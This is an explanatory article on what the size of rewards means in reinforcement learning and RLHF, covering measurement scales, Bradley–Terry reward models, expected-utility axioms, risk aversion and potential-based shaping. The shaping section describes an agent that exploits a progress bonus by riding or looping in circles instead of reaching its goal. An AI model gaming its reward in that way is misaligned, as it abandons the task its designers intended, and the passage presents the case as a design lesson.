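# What the magnitude of reward means and when its scale changes an agent's behaviour

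## What a reward is and what its number could measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The numbers that make up the score are called rewards. The designer of a chess program might give it 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Companies that build language models often train a separate network to grade a model's responses, and use the grades as rewards.

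In both cases it is not obvious what the size of the numbers means. Changing the numbers for the three chess results to 10, 0 and −10 would leave the best way of playing unchanged. Changing them to 1, 0 and −10 would keep the results in the same order, but an agent playing optimally would then aim for a draw in many positions where it would have taken a chance under the original numbers. Decision theorists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers disagree about what such numbers mean and which changes to them should change behaviour.

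### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, explains the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat observes a state (the room temperature) and takes an action (turning the heater on or off). It then receives a reward of 1 if the room is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, and in general it gives a probability for each action in each state. The thermostat starts with a more or less random policy, so the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials the thermostat might learn the rule "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise".

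Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose the heater adds 2° per step, the room loses 1° per step without it, and the room starts at 65°F. If the thermostat keeps the heater on for three steps, the temperatures are 67, 69 and 71, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the thermostat leaves the heater off for one step and then turns it on, the temperatures are 64, 66 and 68, and the return is 0.81. Since policies and environments usually involve chance, the agent should maximise the expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen.

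Because rewards are added together, their sizes determine how much of one outcome makes up for another, as well as which outcome is better. Suppose the designer of the thermostat adds a reward of 0.5 for temperatures that miss the 2° band but come within 4° of the target. Ignoring discounting, two steps of near miss are now worth as much as one step on target. If the reward is 0.9 instead, the three outcomes (on target, near miss, neither) stay in the same order, but two near misses are worth 1.8 times as much as one step on target. Whatever number the designer picks sets this ratio, even if they only meant that near misses are better than nothing.

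### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what measurement is. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) answered the committee by classifying scales according to which changes to their numbers preserve everything the numbers represent.

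Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They show the order in which the runners finished, but not whether the winner was ahead by a hundredth of a second or by a minute. We could relabel the places 1, 2, 3 as 1, 5, 40 and lose nothing, since any change that keeps the order (a monotone transformation) keeps all the information.

Celsius temperature is an interval scale, on which differences can be compared as well. The step from 10° to 20° is as large as the step from 20° to 30°, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. But an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary (*Measurement in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In Fahrenheit the same two objects are at 140° and 86°, a ratio of about 1.6. The only transformations that preserve an interval scale are the positive affine ones, which replace u with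 au + b, where a > 0, and so change only the unit and the zero point.

Length is measured on a ratio scale because it has a true zero. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank in metres, feet or any other unit. Multiplying every length by a positive constant is the only change to the numbers that preserves these ratios.

Ordinal information is knowledge of which option is better. Cardinal information also includes how large one difference between options is relative to another, as on an interval scale.

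The type of scale also determines which statistics make sense. Stevens pointed out that the median case in a set of data stays the median under any change that keeps the order, whereas an item at the mean stays there only under affine changes. An expected return is a mean, so a change that keeps the order of returns can still change which option is best. For example, a certain return of 2 beats an even chance of 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. If every return is squared, the outcomes keep their order, but the certain option is worth 4 and the gamble 4.5, so the gamble is now better. By Stevens's test, a scale that still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values is not even an interval scale. Psychologists routinely averaged numbers that were strictly only ordinal, often with fruitful results, and Stevens saw little use in forbidding it. But he warned that such averages are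 wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

### How human comparisons become a score

A designer can write down a formula for a thermostat's reward, but nobody can write one for how helpful an answer is or how good a poem is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's choices, in three steps. Lambert gives approximate figures for the recipe used to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training methods ChatGPT largely shared.

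1. Developers take a network that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on about 10,000 examples of good responses, so that it answers questions instead of rambling on from them.
2. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark which is better. For InstructGPT they ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the developers split each ranking into pairs (nine responses give 36 pairs). To these choices the developers fit a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of text.
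3. The language model writes responses to another 31,000 or so prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the score.

In the terms used for the thermostat example, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action and the score is the reward. In the standard setup, the episode ends after one response, so there are no later rewards to discount and the return equals the reward.

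Step 2 needs a bridge from choices to numbers, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and takes the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ to be

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose one response scores 3 and another scores 2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

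The curve is an assumption. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents it as one of a family of random utility models, in which each response has a hidden reward and the judge sees that reward with random noise added, then picks the response whose noisy reward is highest. Noise that follows a Gumbel distribution gives the formula above, while other noise gives other formulas. If the cumulative normal curve replaced σ, the same gap of 1 would mean an 84% chance that the judge picks the response with the higher reward.

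To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. If 73 out of 100 people prefer one response to another, the average loss is 0.69 when the reward model scores the two equally, 0.58 when it scores the preferred response 1 higher, and 0.86 when it scores that response 3 higher. The loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose one response over the other. Whether it also tracks how much more they value the preferred response is a separate empirical question.

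This calculation uses only the difference between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Suppose two poems written for one prompt score 3 and 2, while two proofs written for another score −4 and −5. Both gaps are 1, so in each pair the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response is 73%. If we add 100 to the scores of both proofs, making them 96 and 95, the scores fit the human comparisons as well as before. Nobody compared a poem with a proof, so we cannot learn from the data whether the better poem is a better response than the better proof. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by a function f(x) of the prompt alone, and states that equivalent reward functions imply the same preference probabilities. A trained reward model still outputs a definite number for every response,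 and earlier developers often shifted the scores to average zero. But the comparisons do not fix each prompt's zero point, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cautions that the absolute value of such a score has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning.

The unit, by contrast, is fixed. Doubling all the scores turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88%, which can be tested against the data. Within a prompt, Bradley–Terry scores therefore have a fixed unit and an arbitrary zero, the reverse of length, so they don't fit neatly into any of Stevens's types.

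### Training against the score

If step 3 did nothing but raise the score, the language model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to grade highly. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that step 1 produced. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

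where the expectation runs over prompts and over the responses that the policy π gives to them. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

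This objective has an exact solution, which shows what the score does to behaviour:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. If the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses, and their scores differ by 1, the trained model favours the higher-scoring one by 73 to 27 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.1. The choice of zero point doesn't change the optimum, because adding f(x) to every score for a prompt multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

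Training approaches this solution in small steps, which depend on the advantage of each action. An action's advantage is the expected return after taking it minus the average return expected from that state under the current policy. Developers often estimate it by subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the mean of a batch. For example, if four responses score 3, 2, 2 and 1, their advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1. A policy-gradient update changes the model's parameters to make responses with positive advantage more likely and responses with negative advantage less likely. The advantage multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability, so doubling the advantage doubles that response's contribution to the overall gradient.

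RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. For open-ended tasks, they may have another language model grade the answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and combine the grades into one number. Neither method determines how large the rewards should be. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that an automatic check can show that an answer is correct without determining what to reward or by how much, since a developer may also care about style, consistency or length and has to choose a number for each.

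### Five answers

What, then, does the size of a reward mean? The literature contains five main answers.

- Reward numbers express the odds at which an agent should accept a gamble, so the relative sizes of differences have meaning while the unit and the zero point have none.
- Only the best policy counts, and a change in the numbers matters if and only if it changes which policy is best.
- The ranking is enough: once we know which outcome or response is better, the gaps add nothing that training needs.
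- Gaps should record how much more people value one response than another, and designers have to measure this strength of preference because bare choices do not reveal it.
- The size of a reward is a setting of the training algorithm, much like a learning rate, and governs how hard each update pushes the policy.

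## The view that reward numbers express choices between gambles

The first answer comes from decision theory. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numbers for outcomes from choices between gambles. These numbers, called utilities, reflect the odds at which someone would give up a sure thing for a chance of something better. The argument for reading rewards the same way is that an agent that maximises expected return chooses as if its returns were utilities, whatever the designer meant by them.

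### The axioms and the theorem

A lottery is a set of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, set them out, the four axioms concern a person's preferences among lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
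- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M if and only if (1 − p)L + pN is at least as good as (1 − p)M + pN, for every N and every p below 1.

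Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate it with two coins that have the same bias. Both coins yield chocolate on tails, but on heads the first yields an apple and the second yields a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however biased the coins are. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that the toss has already happened but nobody has seen the result. The choice of coin makes no difference if the result was tails, and the first coin is better if it was heads.

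Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

The proof builds u from indifference between a sure outcome and a gamble. It sets u(A) = 1 for the best outcome A and u(C) = 0 for the worst outcome C. For any outcome B in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which the person is indifferent between B for sure and the gamble pA + (1 − p)C, and the proof sets u(B) = p. If u(B) = 0.6, the person would therefore swap B for the gamble if the chance of A were above 60% and keep B if it were below.

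We can also use these numbers to rank more complicated lotteries. Independence allows us to replace each outcome x in a lottery with the gamble on A and C that the person finds equally good. This reduces the lottery to one gamble on A and C, in which the chance of A is Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), the lottery's expected utility. Anyone who prefers A to C wants that chance to be as high as possible, so they choose the lottery with the higher expected utility.

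To prove uniqueness, suppose that the expected value of another function v ranks all lotteries in the same order. The person is indifferent between B and the gamble that defined u(B), so v must give the two the same value:

$$v(B) = u(B)\,v(A) + \big(1-u(B)\big)\,v(C) = \big[v(A)-v(C)\big]\,u(B) + v(C).$$

This has the form au(B) + b, where a = v(A) − v(C) is positive because A is better than C. Conversely, replacing u with au + b changes every expected utility E[u] to aE[u] + b, which preserves the order of lotteries.

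### Three outcomes on three scales

Suppose that u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.6 and u(C) = 0, and that an agent can have either B for sure or an even chance of A or C.

| Scale | A | B | C | Even gamble on A and C | Better option | (B − C) ÷ (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | B | 1.5 |
| 10u + 5 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 10 | B | 1.5 |
| u² | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.5 | gamble | 0.56 |

Squaring the rewards keeps the three outcomes in order, but the agent now needs only a 36% chance of A to take a gamble, down from 60%, so it takes the even gamble.

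The last column shows why the affine change is harmless. The added 5 cancels when we subtract one value from another, and the factor of 10 cancels when we divide. The ratio that survives is a betting ratio. At the break-even chance p, the possible gain from gambling balances the possible loss:

$$p\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big] = (1-p)\,\big[u(B)-u(C)\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{u(B)-u(C)}{u(A)-u(B)} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 1.5.$$

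The agent will risk B only at odds of at least 3 to 2. Bowling and colleagues show that the sizes of preferences can be compared without numbers. Saying that someone prefers W to X by as much as they prefer Y to Z amounts to saying that they are indifferent between an even gamble on W and Z and an even gamble on X and Y, because u(W) − u(X) = u(Y) − u(Z) rearranges to u(W) + u(Z) = u(X) + u(Y).

It matters whether we square the utilities before or after averaging them. If we average first, B still ranks higher, by 0.36 to 0.25. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call this kind of utility relatively cardinal, because it is unique up to an affine transformation only once we have decided to rank lotteries by their average utility. Developers make that decision when they train an agent to maximise expected return.

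There is less reason to treat a reward model's scores as utilities in this sense, because the people who compare responses never choose between gambles. Training still averages the scores as if they reflected such choices.

### From histories to sums of rewards

An agent usually acts for many steps, so the outcome is a whole history of states and actions. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. The four axioms are not enough to establish this hypothesis, because they give each history one utility, which may not be divisible into rewards for single steps.

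Suppose a delivery robot can reach a depot by road or by canal, and can then leave by the left or the right gate. The four axioms allow it to prefer the left gate after the road and the right gate after the canal, though it would have to remember its route to act on that preference. If the state at the depot doesn't include the route, no Markov reward (one that depends only on the latest step) can express this preference.

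Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude these cases with an axiom they call memorylessness: if one lottery over futures is better than another, it stays better after any past that leads to the same state. The rest follows from the uniqueness half of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Putting a step t in front of every possible future τ doesn't change the person's preferences among the futures. The utilities with t in front and the utilities without it therefore represent the same preferences, so one set must be a positive affine transformation of the other:

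$$u(t\cdot\tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau), \qquad m(t) > 0.$$

Here r(t) is a reward for the step, and m(t) is a multiplier on everything that comes after it.

Bowling and colleagues pin down the multiplier with an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, a step t in front of two histories shrinks the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. The easiest case is γ(t) = 1. The agent has an even chance of history X or history Y, and must go through t first in one of the two cases. The axiom is that it doesn't care which. In utilities,

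$$\tfrac12\big[r(t)+m(t)u(X)\big]+\tfrac12 u(Y) = \tfrac12\big[r(t)+m(t)u(Y)\big]+\tfrac12 u(X),$$

and if X and Y differ in utility, this holds only when m(t) = 1. The return is then a plain sum of rewards, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach through an axiom of their own, additivity. If γ(t) is the same number below 1 at every step, we get the usual discounted return. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and some discount γ(t) represent them. The discount factor is therefore as much a part of the agent's preferences as the rewards are.

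The zero point cannot be chosen as freely as it could for single outcomes. In both papers, the empty history has utility 0, and the reward is unique only up to a positive scale factor. Suppose a robot in a maze receives −1 per step until it finds the exit. If we add 2 to each step's reward, the robot earns 1 for each step it stays inside and has no reason to leave. Adding a constant is harmless when all histories have the same length, or when they run forever under a constant discount, because every return then rises by the same amount.

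Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an even stronger axiom for tasks in which only the final state counts, such as chess. The utility of a history is then some function of its final state minus the same function of its starting state, which is the kind of difference used in potential-based shaping.

### Goals that break the axioms

Markov rewards cannot express some goals that a designer might reasonably have. Suppose the designer wants the agent to go left in one room and right in another, but doesn't mind which is which. David Abel and colleagues published an example of this type in 2021. If left-then-right and right-then-left are both optimal under a Markov reward, both directions must be equally good in each room, so going left in both rooms is also optimal. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference. A Markov reward can express the goal if the state includes what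 the agent did in the first room.

Constraints can make an agent's preferences violate independence. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent must maximise the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected total of a second reward from falling below zero. A "fast" history earns 1 of the first reward and −1 of the second, and a "slow" history earns 0 of the first and 1 of the second. Going fast for certain breaks the constraint, but an even lottery over fast and slow satisfies it, so the agent prefers the lottery.

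Mixing each of these two options half and half with going slow turns the lottery into a one-in-four chance of going fast, worth 0.25 of the first reward. Going fast for certain becomes an even chance of going fast, worth 0.5, and now satisfies the constraint. The preference reverses, even though both options were mixed with the same thing.

Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists found in many experiments that people also violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that emerges from pursuing it. This reply works for a designer who can write down a consistent goal, but it helps less when developers have to infer the goal from people's inconsistent choices.

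### Why caution is hard to write as a reward

Designers often want an agent to be cautious. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. An agent that maximises expected return takes the gamble, because it averages 5.5. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern view, if the designer prefers the sure 5, the returns do not match the designer's utilities. The standard remedy in economics is to apply a concave function, one that flattens out as it rises. With the square root function, the sure 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average.

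Skalse and Abate prove that the designer cannot, in general, write a new reward function whose return is always the square root of the old return. Their result applies to Markov rewards with a constant discount factor γ of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practical cases. If two such rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order of return, one return is a positive affine transformation of the other. So, for any nontrivial reward, no Markov reward produces the exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utilities that economists use for risk aversion.

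For a smooth transformation f, a short argument shows why. Suppose a step has reward r under the old function and r′ under the new one, and the rest of the history has old return g. If the new return is always f of the old one, then

$$f(r+\gamma g) = r' + \gamma f(g)$$

for every g. Differentiating both sides with respect to g gives f′(r + γg) = f′(g), so f has the same slope at g as at r + γg. We can repeat the step from g to r + γg as often as we like, and it always closes in on the same point, r/(1 − γ). The slope at every g must therefore equal the slope at that point, so f is a straight line.

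Skalse and Abate also give the intuition that a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that looks only at the current state, but a cautious agent may need to know how much it has already earned. Without discounting, the square-root agent prefers the sure 5 if it has earned nothing so far. If it has already earned 100, the sure option is worth √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble is worth the average of √111 and √100, about 10.27, so it gambles even though it faces the same choice.

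A designer can get around this result. In a tree-shaped environment, where every history ends at its own leaf, the designer can assign any utility to each leaf. But this requires knowing the whole tree, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in another environment. Another option is to include the running total in the state. Without discounting, the designer can then set the reward at each step to the change in the square root of the total, so that the rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

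Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's multipliers allow a third way, for one type of caution. For an undiscounted return G, let the utility be 1 − 2^(−G). A step that used to earn r now earns 1 − 2^(−r) and multiplies all later rewards by 2^(−r). For example, a step that used to earn 1 now earns 0.5 and halves all later rewards. This agent prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2, because the sure 1 has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.375. Its choice doesn't depend on what it has already earned.

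In all these results, a goal is a ranking of histories or policies. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a designer who wants only one particular deterministic policy can get it with a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate think a reward should do more than this, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy. The reward therefore also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

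### Attitude to risk and strength of preference

The oldest objection to this view is that the gambles a person will accept depend on both how much they value the outcomes and how they feel about taking risks. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) gives the example of someone who is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so economists would normally call this person risk-averse. But perhaps going from none to three is as big an improvement for them as going from three to eight. Then, compared with having three oranges, the gamble offers an even chance of an equal gain or loss, and their indifference reveals no dislike of risk. Another person might value every orange equally and give the same answer because they hate gambling, so the two people would have identical utilities despite valuing oranges differently.

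To separate the two causes, Dyer and Sarin use a measurable value function v, which ranks outcomes and whose differences rank improvements. If going from x to w is a bigger improvement than going from z to y, then v(w) − v(x) is larger than v(y) − v(z). *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) gives the example of a young doctor who rates five cities where she might work. She gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. Moving from Boston to San Francisco is therefore a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago.

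Like utility, v is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so both are interval scales, but their values can still differ. If we divide the doctor's ratings by 100, San Francisco, Boston and Ann Arbor get 1, 0.6 and 0, the same numbers as A, B and C above. But her ratings didn't come from choices between gambles. She might well refuse to give up Boston for a gamble between San Francisco and Ann Arbor unless the chance of San Francisco was at least 80%, and her utility for Boston would then be 0.8.

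If we write utility as a function of value, u(x) = f(v(x)), the usual measure of risk aversion splits into two parts:

$$-\frac{u''(x)}{u'(x)} \;=\; -\frac{v''(x)}{v'(x)} \;+\; v'(x)\left(-\frac{f''(v(x))}{f'(v(x))}\right).$$

The first term on the right measures how quickly additional units lose their value, and the second measures the remaining attitude to risk. The left side is zero for someone who ranks gambles by the average number of oranges. If each additional orange is worth less to them than the one before, the first term is positive, so the second must be negative, which means they enjoy risk.

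The dispute goes back to the reception of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Baccelli and Mongin argue that some economists were wrong to think the book's theorem had brought back the measurable utility of the nineteenth century. In *Between Worlds*, Moscati and Zappia (2024) credit Daniel Ellsberg's 1954 article with first clarifying the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used "utility". Dyer and Sarin cite the same article against inferring strength of preference from choices between lotteries, on the ground that the axioms for strength of preference do not involve risk. They cite John Harsanyi for the opposing view, that a person's choices between gambles should depend only on how strongly they prefer the outcomes.

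The evidence favours Ellsberg on how people actually choose. *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes* reports an experiment that measured value and utility functions for the same people, in a decision that didn't involve money. The two functions were not equivalent, and an S-shaped curve gave the best conversion from value to utility. This doesn't refute Harsanyi, whose claim was about how people ought to choose.

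Defenders of expected utility can reasonably reply that strength-of-preference judgements don't correspond to any choice, real or hypothetical, so it is hard to know what would make one correct. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". People also don't need to separate strength of preference from caution about risk in order to choose. If the doctor insists on an 80% chance of San Francisco, her utility for Boston is 0.8, and that number already includes her caution. Dyer and Sarin concede that someone who only wants to rank lotteries has no reason to separate the two.

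The reply assumes that utilities of outcomes can account for every attitude to chance, and a later example of Ellsberg's casts doubt on this. One ball is drawn from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than black, and the second that they think black is more likely than red, so no assignment of probabilities and utilities fits both. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* (Bradley, 2015) explains the pattern by dropping the assumption that the value of a chance of some good is proportional to the value of the good.

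A reward designer has to distinguish ratings of outcomes from numbers that express choices between gambles. If the designer enters the doctor's ratings as rewards, the agent will give up Boston for any gamble with more than a 60% chance of San Francisco, even if the other possible outcome is Ann Arbor. Dyer and Sarin suggest collecting only value functions from experts, then converting them to utilities with the risk attitude of the group or of whoever represents the organisation making the decision. In a single-step task, a designer can apply the conversion directly to the reward. Over many steps, the conversion applies to the whole return, and Skalse and Abate's result is an obstacle unless the state includes the running total of reward.

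## The view that only changes to the best policy matter

On the second view, differences between sets of rewards have no meaning if the sets lead to the same best policy, as many do. A designer who trains a robot to cross a building, for example, cares about what the robot does after training, and rarely about the odds at which it would gamble.

This lets designers make learning easier. If the only reward is at the far side of the building, the robot may wander for a long time before it earns anything, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of course notes, traces the idea to B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 described how to build up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple actions. It is hard to find additions that speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

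### A bonus that sends the agent in circles

Suppose an agent starts in state s₁, from which it can only move to s₂. From s₂ it can go back to s₁ or on to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the best policy, the agent goes straight to the goal and gets a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move from s₁ to s₂ and leaves the way back free. Going straight to the goal now earns 3 + 9 = 12. But the agent can also move back and forth for ever and collect the bonus on every second step:

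$$3 + 0.81\cdot 3 + 0.81^2\cdot 3 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-0.81} \approx 15.8.$$

The best policy now never reaches the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. According to their account, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

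The obvious fix is to penalise the return. The penalty has to be 3/0.9 ≈ 3.33 to cancel the bonus of 3, because it comes one step later and is discounted by 0.9. A penalty of 3 would be discounted to 2.7, leaving a net gain of 0.3 per round.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For each step from s to s′, the designer then adds

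$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the original reward. In the example, let Φ(s₁) = 0, Φ(s₂) = 3.33 and Φ(goal) = 0. The move from s₁ to s₂ still earns a bonus of 0.9 × 3.33 = 3, but the way back now costs 3.33, and so does the step to the goal, which pays 6.67 instead of 10. A round trip is worth 3 − 0.9 × 3.33 = 0. Going straight to the goal is worth 3 + 0.9 × 6.67 = 9, exactly as it was without a bonus.

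The rule works for any potential function, however badly chosen, because the additions cancel along the way. Over T steps they sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so only the two end terms of the sum remain. In a task that never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as T grows if the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, it is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does.

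The same holds from any later state. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows some fixed policy. After shaping, it becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the actions' advantages don't change and the best action stays the best.

Klassen also works through Ng and colleagues' own proof, which reaches the same equation for the best policy without summing over whole histories. It starts from the Bellman equation, according to which the value Q\* of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

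$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. The equation has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1, so Q\* − Φ is the optimal value function after shaping.

### One step's reward has no meaning alone

The table below shows the two-state example under five sets of rewards. In the last three rows, the designer has used potential-based shaping.

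| Rewards | s₁ → s₂ | s₂ → s₁ | s₂ → goal | Looping for ever | Finishing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Flat bonus of 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 15.8 | 12 |
| Φ(s₁) = 0, Φ(s₂) = 3.33 | 3 | −3.33 | 6.67 | 0 | 9 |
| Φ(s₁) = 0, Φ(s₂) = −10 | −9 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| Φ(s₁) = 9, Φ(s₂) = 10 | 0 | −1.9 | 0 | −9 | 0 |

The move from s₁ to s₂ earns 3 in both the second and third rows, but the best policies in those rows are opposite. In the fourth row, the same move earns −9 although it is the right move, and turning back earns 10 although it is a mistake. An observer who sees only the reward for one step therefore cannot tell whether the step was good, or how good. But in all four rows without the flat bonus, turning back at s₂ and then behaving optimally yields 1.9 less than going on to the goal.

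In the last row, each potential equals the best return that the agent could expect from that state under the original rewards. Ng and colleagues recommended this choice because it makes the task easy. Every correct action now earns 0 and the only mistake immediately earns −1.9, so an agent that looks one step ahead behaves perfectly. A designer who knew these values exactly would already have solved the task, but designers can often guess them, for instance from the distance to the goal.

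### Is any other addition safe?

Whether the flat bonus does harm depends on the rest of the environment. If the reward for reaching the goal were 15, finishing would be worth 3 + 13.5 = 16.5, more than the 15.8 from looping, and the agent would finish. But Ng and colleagues proved that for any addition without the potential form, there is some environment in which it can make a worse policy the best one. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment works can therefore safely add only potential-based rewards, though multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant is also safe.

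*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains the result by analogy with physics. The energy needed to lift a weight against gravity depends on its starting and ending heights, not on the path between them. Similarly, an addition to the reward has the potential form if and only if its discounted total along an endless history depends only on the starting state.

Suppose an addition to the reward does not have this form, and it totals 5 along one history and 2 along another from the same state. In an environment where the agent can choose between the two histories and the second earns 1 more under the original reward, the addition makes the first better by 2.

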